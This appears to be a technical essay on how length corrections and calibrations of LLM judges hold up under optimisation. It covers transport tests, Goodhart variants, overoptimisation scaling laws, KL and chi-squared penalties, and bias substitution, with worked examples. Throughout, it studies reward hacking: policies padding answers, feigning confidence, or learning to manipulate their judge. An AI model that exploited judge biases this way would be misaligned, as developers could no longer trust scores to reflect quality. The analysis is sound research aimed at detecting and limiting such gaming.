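A developer fits a length penalty, a regression curve or a projection once, on audit data, and then leaves it alone while the policy changes. This works only if the relation between the score, the measured features and the true reward stays the same for the new policy, which is the *fixed-bias assumption*. Let $\phi$ be the measured features, $\pi_0$ the policy behind the audit data and $\pi'$ the policy after optimisation. The assumption is then

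$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,s - r^{*} \mid \phi\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,s - r^{*} \mid \phi\,] \;=\; g(\phi)$$

where $g$ is the fitted correction. If it holds, the corrected score $s - g(\phi)$ is right on average for both policies. It rests on four premises, and optimisation can break each of them.

A learned correction assumes that the bias depends only on the measured features. A length correction takes the same amount off the score of every 400-word answer, whether the words are worked examples or repetition. That may be accurate on average, but optimisation favours answers whose bias is larger than the average for their length.

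The function also has to stay the same for the new policy. Suppose a judge overrates 400-word answers by one point because a third of a typical 400-word answer is filler. If training produces 400-word answers that are two thirds filler, the judge will overrate them by more, and the old correction will be too small.

The new answers have to fall within the range on which the developer fitted the function. The length curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted flattened after about 100 tokens, so a developer with only short answers would have fitted a straight line and extended it too far into longer ones. Optimisation also moves answers towards high scores, where audit data are scarce. The winner of a best-of-64 selection typically comes from around the top sixty-fourth of answers, and a sample of 1,000 audit answers has only about 16 in that range.

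Finally, the assumption requires that no unmeasured feature starts to matter more than it did in the audit. If nearly all the audit answers sound equally confident, a judge's preference for confidence adds about the same amount to each score and doesn't affect how the answers compare. Once a policy learns to sound certain, that preference starts to affect the results, and a length term doesn't correct for it.

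### A worked example with padding

A correction can be exact on the audit data and still go wrong afterwards. Let $K$ be the substance in an answer and $P$ the padding, both in hundreds of words. The true quality is $K$, but the judge gives credit for both and scores the answer $K + P$. In the audit data, every answer is half padding, so $P = K$. Subtracting half the length then gives exactly the true quality:

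$$(K+P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(K+P) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}(K+P) \;=\; K \quad \text{when } P = K$$

| Answer | Substance $K$ | Padding $P$ | Judge's score | Corrected score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit answer, 300 words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Audit answer, 400 words | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimised answer, 400 words | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The optimised answer is no longer than some of the audit answers, so a length check would find nothing unusual. Only the mix of substance and padding has changed. The corrected score still rises by half a point for every hundred words, whether they are substance or padding. If padding is easier to produce, a policy trained on this score will add padding.

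More audit data of the same kind would not help. When $P = K$, the score $cK + (1-c)P$ equals the true quality for any $c$. Subtracting half the length gives $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and subtracting the padding, which is the right correction, gives $c = 1$. The two corrections give the same score on every audit answer but differ by a full point on the optimised one. To tell them apart, a developer needs answers in which substance and padding vary separately, and a way to measure at least one of them.

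The length correction still helps here, reducing the judge's overestimate of the optimised answer from three points to one.

### Transport and the mean residual

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a correction still holds. The correction is a *calibration*, a fitted function $f(S, X)$ that takes a judge's score $S$ and other information $X$, such as the answer's length, and estimates the label $Y$ that a better and more expensive grader would give. That grader may be a human expert, but in experiments it is often a *gold judge*, a stronger judge or larger reward model that stands in for the true reward.

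The difference between the label and the calibrated score is the residual. A calibration *transports* to a new policy if the mean residual on that policy's answers is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\,Y - f(S,X)\,\big] = 0$$

The mean residual is the policy's average label minus its average calibrated score, so it measures the error in the calibrated average. To test for transport, a developer labels a sample of the new policy's answers, averages the residuals and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. In the padding example, a policy that always gave the optimised answer would have a mean residual of −1.

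A mean residual other than zero can have two causes. If $\mu_{\pi}$ is the average label for a given score and features under policy $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y - f] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mu_{\pi'} - \mu_{\pi_0}]}_{\text{the relation changed}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mu_{\pi_0} - f]}_{\text{the original fit was poor}}$$

Labelling more answers from the original policy shrinks the poor-fit term, at least where that policy produces answers, but doesn't reduce the error from a changed relation.

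Landesberg and Narayan distinguish a failure of transport from a change in prompts. A correction fitted on maths questions may fail on legal ones even if the policy is the same. Transport can fail even when the prompts are identical if the new policy writes a different kind of answer, because the judge's bias depends on the kind of answer.

Transport is a weaker condition than the fixed-bias assumption, because errors can cancel. Suppose half of a policy's answers have $K=1$ and $P=3$, and the other half have $K=3$ and $P=1$. They all get a corrected score of 2, with residuals of −1 and +1 that average to zero. The corrected score gives the right average for this policy, but best-of-n could only pick at random between answers of quality 1 and quality 3. Passing the test therefore supports a claim about the policy's average quality, but it doesn't show that the score is safe to optimise further.

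A high correlation between score and quality is even weaker evidence. In medical statistics, a surrogate is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a slower outcome, such as survival. The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. Landesberg and Narayan apply the idea to judges, where the policy is the treatment, the judge's score is the surrogate, and quality is the outcome.

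The padding example can produce the paradox. Suppose the old policy writes as much padding as substance and averages $K = 1.5$, while the new one writes three times as much padding as substance and averages $K = 1$. Within each policy, the corrected score is exactly proportional to quality, so the correlation is perfect. Yet moving from the old policy to the new one raises the average corrected score from 1.5 to 2 and lowers average quality from 1.5 to 1. A developer who measured the correlation again on the new policy's answers would still find it perfect, but the mean residual would again be −1.

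### The Causal Judge Evaluation experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with five policies answering every prompt. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano and the gold judge was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. Both received the same instructions and scored each answer from 0 to 100, which Landesberg and Narayan rescaled to 0–1.

The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration on a labelled sample, whose size they varied between runs. They fitted a smooth function of the judge's score and the answer's length, ranked the answers by its output, and then fitted a non-decreasing curve from rank to label.

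The judge's raw scores ranked pairs of policies correctly 90.9% of the time. Calibrating on the score alone raised this to 91.8%, and calibrating on both score and length raised it to 94.4%. Accuracy reached 99% when using all the prompts, with labels for 5% of them.

The gain in estimating each policy's average quality was larger. Excluding the deliberately unhelpful policy, the typical error fell from 0.083 with raw scores to 0.026 with the length-aware calibration. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for bias and uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

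They then tested whether the calibration fitted on the base policy transported to the other four.

| Policy | Difference from the base policy | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | New random seed only | 80% | Transported |
| Modified prompt | Told to imagine parallel universes and choose the answer that helps the user most | 49% | Transported |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 405B | 19% | Transported |
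| Unhelpful | Told to confuse and mislead the user | 26% | Failed, mean residual −0.31 |

The calibrated scores overstated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they still correctly ranked the policy last. All five policies answered the same prompts, so a change in prompts cannot explain this error.

Overlap in the table is the share of the base policy's answers that would be typical of the other policy, judging by the probability the other policy gives them. The measure is rough, since even the clone scored 80% where an exact copy should score 90%. Even so, the larger model had the least overlap and passed, while the unhelpful policy had slightly more and failed. The kind of change mattered more than distance from the original policy, which was a poor guide to whether the calibration still worked.

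The three passes are weaker evidence than they seem. The clone is a check on the method, and the two altered policies that passed had average quality close to the base policy's. The failure is also limited evidence about optimisation, because the unhelpful policy was not optimised against the judge. It was instructed to write bad answers, whereas optimisation would push a policy towards high scores.

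The labels came from a stronger model. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano both overrate long answers, the residuals will not show this shared bias. Landesberg and Narayan treat the match between the labels and what people want as an assumption outside their method.

A smaller experiment on programming problems avoided that difficulty by using unit tests as labels. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, predicted whether each program would pass, and Landesberg and Narayan calibrated its predictions on GPT-4o's programs. The calibration also held for GPT-4o with two other prompts. It failed for a policy told to write buggy code, with a mean residual of −0.280. The judge scored 31% of that policy's programs below the base policy's tenth percentile, where the calibration had little data.

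It also failed for GPT-4o-mini's own programs, with a mean residual of −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to self-preference, since the judge and the policy were the same model. But GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's passed 80.9%, a gap of 6.5 points that matches the mean residual. The calibrated scores apparently did not reflect this drop in quality at all, which is a simpler explanation for the failure. The two policies that passed the transport test had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, so a calibration that gave every program a score of 87.4% would have done equally well on them. Passing the mean residual test is therefore weak evidence that a calibration transfers when the new policy is about as good as the old one.

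### Which relation stays fixed

A calibration assumes that answers with a given score have the same average quality as when it was fitted. That average can change even if the judge's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, 73% of the approved answers are good. If the policy improves until 80% of its answers are good, the figure rises to 91%, and a calibration fitted on the old policy will underestimate the quality of the new one.

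A method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 makes the opposite assumption, that the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers are fixed. It uses those rates to work back from the overall approval rate to the share of good answers. Landesberg and Narayan compared this method with calibration on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers by estimating how often people preferred the first answer, which was about 51% of the time in the test data. When they changed the share in the calibration data to 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimates were 0.14 too low or too high, respectively, while the older method's average error stayed below 0.007. When the shares matched, calibration was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for the older method.

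The older method is therefore the safer choice if a new policy changes only the proportion of good answers. Both assumptions fail in the padding example, where the raw score of an answer of quality 1 rises from 2 to 4. This changes both the score the judge gives to answers of a given quality and the average quality of answers with a given score.

### Judges that score answers from newer models

Developers who fine-tune a judge face a similar problem, because they train it on answers from today's models and then use it to judge answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Their main data were olympiad-style maths problems, of which the older models solved 17% to 26% and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct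 answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one in both orders. Both groups of models answered the same test questions, so only the answers differed.

Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, using three methods for each. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers many subjects, six judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points.

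Much of this loss may come from harder test items, since a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. Without judge training, the three models also lost an average of 3.5 points of accuracy on the newer maths answers, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges.

On the newer models' maths answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were also more accurate on newer answers than on older ones, the reverse of the original pattern. Harder items cannot explain that reversal, so the judges must have learned something specific to the answers they trained on.

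This evidence is only indirectly about corrections, because Singh and colleagues measured how often whole fine-tuned judges pick the right answer, whereas a correction targets one bias. The newer models were also ordinary releases that nobody had optimised against these judges. Changes in the questions could matter more than changes in the answers, since the judges scored up to 10.2 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data.

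### The case for a fixed correction

Small changes in a policy may leave the relation intact. If labels and calibrated scores both run from 0 to 1, and a new policy differs from the old one on 5% of its answers, the mean residual can move by at most 0.1. Larger changes can also be harmless, as they were for the larger Llama model. A developer can check whether the relation still holds, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest that 50 to 200 labels per policy are enough for a first test.

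There is a theoretical argument as well, and it applies even to strong optimisation. Best-of-n on the corrected score changes an answer's probability only through that score. So does the ideal KL-penalised policy, which scales each answer's probability by $e^{\tilde{r}/\beta}$. If two answers to the same prompt have the same corrected score, their relative probability stays the same, and so does the average quality of answers at that score:

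$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[\,r^{*} \mid x, \tilde{r}\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,r^{*} \mid x, \tilde{r}\,]$$

If the corrected score equals average quality for every prompt and at every score level before optimisation, it still does so afterwards, however hard the developer optimises.

Few corrections meet that condition. Developers usually fit them across all prompts at once, which can leave a bias among answers to the same prompt, as Fein and colleagues found for length. Audit data also contain few of the very high-scoring answers that strong optimisation selects, so a correction can be badly wrong on those answers without anyone noticing.

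Actual training also does more than reweight the starting model's answers. Each weight update affects many answers at once, and over many steps the policy can learn to write answers that the starting model would almost never have produced. In the padding example, the audit policy never writes an answer with three times as much padding as substance, so selecting among its answers can't produce one, but a training run that gradually increases the share of padding could.

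## What happens when a policy optimises an imperfect score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A corrected judge score becomes a target when a developer trains or selects a policy with it. The correction may have removed most of the error on the audit data, but optimisation then exploits whatever error remains.

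### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can affect a judge score even after a developer has corrected it for length.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the corrected score is true quality plus a random error, the winner of a best-of-n selection is probably good, but it is probably also lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect. When quality $r^{*}$ and error $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $\tilde r$ is

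$$\mathbb{E}[r^{*} \mid \tilde r] = \mathbb{E}[r^{*}] + \big(\tilde r - \mathbb{E}[r^{*}]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^{*})}{\mathrm{Var}(r^{*}) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1.6 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to handle, because Bayesian reasoning gives the right discount. But applying the same discount to every answer doesn't change which one scores highest, so a correction has to remove some of the error to improve the selection.

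Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the developer observed the relation between score and quality. The developer may have fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line through short answers, or the relation itself may change outside that range. For example, extra detail might help readers up to 800 words but make them give up after that, and even a perfect fit on short answers would not predict the change.

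Causal Goodhart occurs when a policy optimises a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose careful answers tend to cite sources, and the length-corrected judge rewards citations. In the audit data, answers with citations are more accurate, because care leads to both citations and accuracy. A policy that learns to add citations raises its score without becoming more accurate.

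Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal. Dubois and colleagues used truncated answers to inflate a length-corrected win rate, which would be an example if a company had submitted those answers to a leaderboard. A policy could also be the agent if it learned how its judge works and manipulated it. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for that, and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of the judge as one of four levels at which policies exploit a score.

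Under the regressional formula, quality always rises with the score, but more slowly. If quality falls while the score rises, independent, normally distributed noise cannot fully explain the fall.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. People could not have supplied enough labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each one using best-of-n or PPO.

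The gold judge's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gain grows, and $b$ sets how fast overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between $a$ and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, and $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart.

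The best-of-n formula was chosen based on results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope, but it fitted better than the alternatives tested.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with reward-model size. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas a single pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons improved the models substantially.

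The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. Only these two sizes were tested, which is a weak basis for predictions about much larger policies.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

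In one of their examples, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The reward model picked "A sponge" from the first 10 samples, and the gold judge scored it at 0.48. From 100 samples, the reward model picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold judge scored at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold judge makes mistakes too, and the measured curves understate the harm from any mistakes it shares with the reward model.

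### How far a correction can move the peak

The best-of-n formula peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. If a judge has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 4 nats corresponds to about 147 samples per prompt.

If a correction halves $b$, the peak moves to $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples to reach. The gain there doubles from 1 to 2.

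| Samples per prompt | $d$ | Gain without correction | Gain with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Nobody draws 24 million answers to each prompt, so the correction has moved the peak out of practical reach, but the peak still exists. A developer who tested the correction with best-of-64 or best-of-1,000 would see only improvement and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

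Reinforcement learning can reach the peak more easily than best-of-n sampling can. Doubling $d$ from 2 to 4 takes about 164,000 times as many samples in best-of-n. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty, so doubling $d$ took only about twice as many steps. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at about 2.7, and a correction that halves $b$ moves it to about 20. If the formula holds that far out, the corrected run passes its peak after about seven times as many steps as the uncorrected one, which is well within the range of a long training run.

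The halving of $b$ is hypothetical. Gao and colleagues measured how $b$ shrinks as reward models grow, which is little evidence of how a length correction would change it. A correction that mainly removes noise might raise $a$ instead. If the policy switches to exploiting another bias (*bias substitution*), $b$ may not shrink at all.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain $\Delta$ can't exceed

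$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. With a budget of $K$ nats, a policy can do roughly as well as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers. The developer's $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the quality of any other relevant answers. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average when $m$ is large, and the bound takes $m$ to be the smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$.

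The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who collects 500 times as much data can increase the budget by only about 6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. They got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, but they did not train a policy.

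Gao and colleagues treated the distance at which to stop optimising as something to measure for each reward model, whereas the newer formula makes it depend on the amount of preference data. The ceiling applies however those comparisons are used, so a correction fitted to them can bring a score closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. A correction that adds outside knowledge, such as the fact that length has no value in itself, could raise it, because the theoretical model leaves such knowledge out.

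Under the same model, scarce data doesn't necessarily cause overoptimisation. If the proxy reward scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, the gain levels off instead of falling once the KL budget passes the limit. If the gain does fall, the proxy is overrating the answers it ranks highest.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually check a correction by its average error on audit data. Optimisation can make a very small average error matter a great deal.

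Suppose nearly every answer has a quality of 5 and a corrected score of 5, but one in 10,000 has a quality of 0 and a corrected score of 10. The average error is a thousandth of a point, and an audit of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. Best-of-64 picks a bad answer for 0.6% of prompts, and best-of-10,000 does so for 63%.

Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{5/\beta}$. Bad answers make up 1.5% of the output at $\beta = 1$ and 69% at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the average score rises from 5 to 8.4 while the average quality falls from 5 to 1.6.

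Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same pattern in five environments. In each, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under a starting policy, but unrestrained optimisation of the proxy pushed the true reward below its starting level. One environment was a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of the others. The proxy reward was average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway traffic moved faster while the cars on the ramps stood still.

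Another of the five was a language model trained against a small reward model, with a larger one as the gold judge. The gold score fell from 16.37 before training to 9.16 after unrestrained optimisation.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can shift towards overrated answers. Whether this protects the true reward depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the consequences. They call the distribution of an error $X$ heavy-tailed if large values thin out more slowly than any exponential:

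$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If a score's error exceeds $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$, one answer in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such an answer once in every thousand replies raises its average score by at least a point, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.006 nats. If it uses larger errors more rarely, it can keep the gain while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of its replies stay the same, so the true reward barely changes.

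This doesn't work when errors are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 1, making one in every ten replies an answer overrated by ten standard deviations again adds about a point to the average score. But such answers are so rare that this requires a KL divergence of around 5 nats from the original policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true reward than that model. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward arbitrarily high.

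They doubt that the independence condition holds in practice. In an answer of limited length, padding takes the place of substance, so the answers the judge overrates most are also worse. Light-tailed error doesn't prevent this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They too find that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

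Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. Both reward models are small and old, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Still, heavy tails are probably not the usual reason that true reward falls. Developers can also rule them out by limiting the score, as a 1-to-10 judging scale already does.

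### A length correction in direct preference methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they need no separate reward model that a policy could exploit. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human summaries. As the KL divergence grew, win rates mostly rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. With weak KL penalties, the policies often performed best after a quarter of the training data.

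They then added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion model. This changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and then fell, perhaps more sharply than before. At small KL divergences, the corrected policy had a lower win rate than the uncorrected one but a higher length-adjusted win rate. GPT-4 may have favoured longer summaries, which could explain the lower win rate but less easily explains why it still rose and then fell.

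The result is compatible with the gains that Huang and Zhao and their colleagues got from DPO training on length-corrected preferences, because a correction can improve a policy at a given amount of training without making it any less likely to get worse with further training. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

They also tested whether accuracy on fixed data predicts the outcome. A DPO policy defines an implicit reward, which is higher for answers that the policy has made more probable than they were under the starting model. Among policies of the same model size, the accuracy of this reward in ranking preference pairs had no discernible relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. The experiment is old and used small models and one summarisation task, so its exact peaks are not a guide to current systems.

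### Limiting the pressure

Corrections leave some error behind, so developers also limit how hard they optimise, usually with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without it, but their gold score was not measurably better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

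Stopping early loses little of the possible gain. In the uncorrected example above, best-of-25 achieves 94% of the gain that best-of-147 does, because the curve is flat near the peak. Optimising far past the peak can erase the whole gain. Finding the peak is harder, because the proxy reward keeps rising both before and after it, so someone has to label the policy's own outputs during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence ($\chi^2$), which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favours answers that the starting model almost never gives. In the example with worthless answers, the policy that gives them 69% of the time has a KL divergence of 5.7 nats, about the same as best-of-820, but its chi-squared divergence is about 4,700, compared with about 410 for best-of-820.

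This penalty comes with a guarantee. If the proxy reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the starting policy's answers, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the starting policy. For best-of-n, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. Suppose scores are normally distributed in the same way for every prompt and $r = 0.8$. The formula then guarantees a gain of 0.44 standard deviations for best-of-4 but none for best-of-64. If a correction raises $r$ to 0.95, best-of-64 has a guaranteed gain of 0.63. So a better correlation on audit data does allow more optimisation, provided that the developer also limits the chi-squared divergence.

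In the language model experiment, the gold score rose from 16.37 before training to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27), so the choice of penalty mattered far less than having one. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the highest gold score, which a developer could not have picked without a gold judge.

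Another approach is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, either by averaging them or more cautiously, such as by taking the lowest. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. The studies they cite include one from 2023 in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

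The reason is that the members share errors. If $k$ reward models each have an error variance of $v$, and any two of their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and adding more can't reduce it by more than 50% in total. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. This is to be expected when developers train them on the same preferences, and a panel of judges can share errors in the same way. If annotators favoured confident answers, every model has probably learned to overrate them, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when they all overrate an answer.

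## How removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction changes the score, and even at moderate levels of optimisation, the policy that does best on the new score may rely on a bias that the old policy didn't use. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. The correction reduces one bias, but the policy changes its use of another feature that has no value in itself, and the true reward doesn't improve.

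To detect it, they compare two policies with the same starting model and the same KL penalty. One policy, $\pi$, optimises the uncorrected score, and the other, $\pi'$, optimises the corrected score. Two differences between them matter:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j] \qquad\qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^{*}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{*}]$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in the average of a feature that the correction did not target, such as confidence. $\Delta J$ is the change in the average true reward. Only spurious features count for $\Delta_j$, meaning those that give no further information about the average true reward in the audit data once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Length is often not spurious, because longer answers can contain more useful content. When it isn't spurious, a shift towards longer answers doesn't count as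 substitution, even if most of the extra length is padding.

### A worked example with length and confidence

Suppose that answers vary in quality, length and confidence, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The true reward is quality. Under the starting policy, longer answers tend to be slightly better (a covariance of 0.3) and less confident (a covariance of −0.5), perhaps because they have room for caveats. Quality and confidence are unrelated. The score weights quality by 1, length by 1 and confidence by 0.5.

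If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $w$ is the list of weights, the ideal KL-penalised policy moves the average of each feature by $\Sigma w/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the uncorrected score gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.3 \\ 1.05 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Answers become better and longer, but no more confident. The score rewards confidence, but it also rewards length, which favours answers with more caveats, and the two effects cancel.

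A correction now sets the weight on length to zero and leaves the other weights alone.

| Feature | Shift without correction | Shift with correction | Shift with correction, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Length | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Confidence | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The correction almost eliminates the shift in length, but confidence now rises by half a standard deviation, even though its weight is still 0.5. Confidence rises because the reward for length, now removed, had been holding it down. Quality improves less than before because the reward for length had also favoured better answers. An audit of the corrected score would find no fault, since the length coefficient is zero and the others have not changed.

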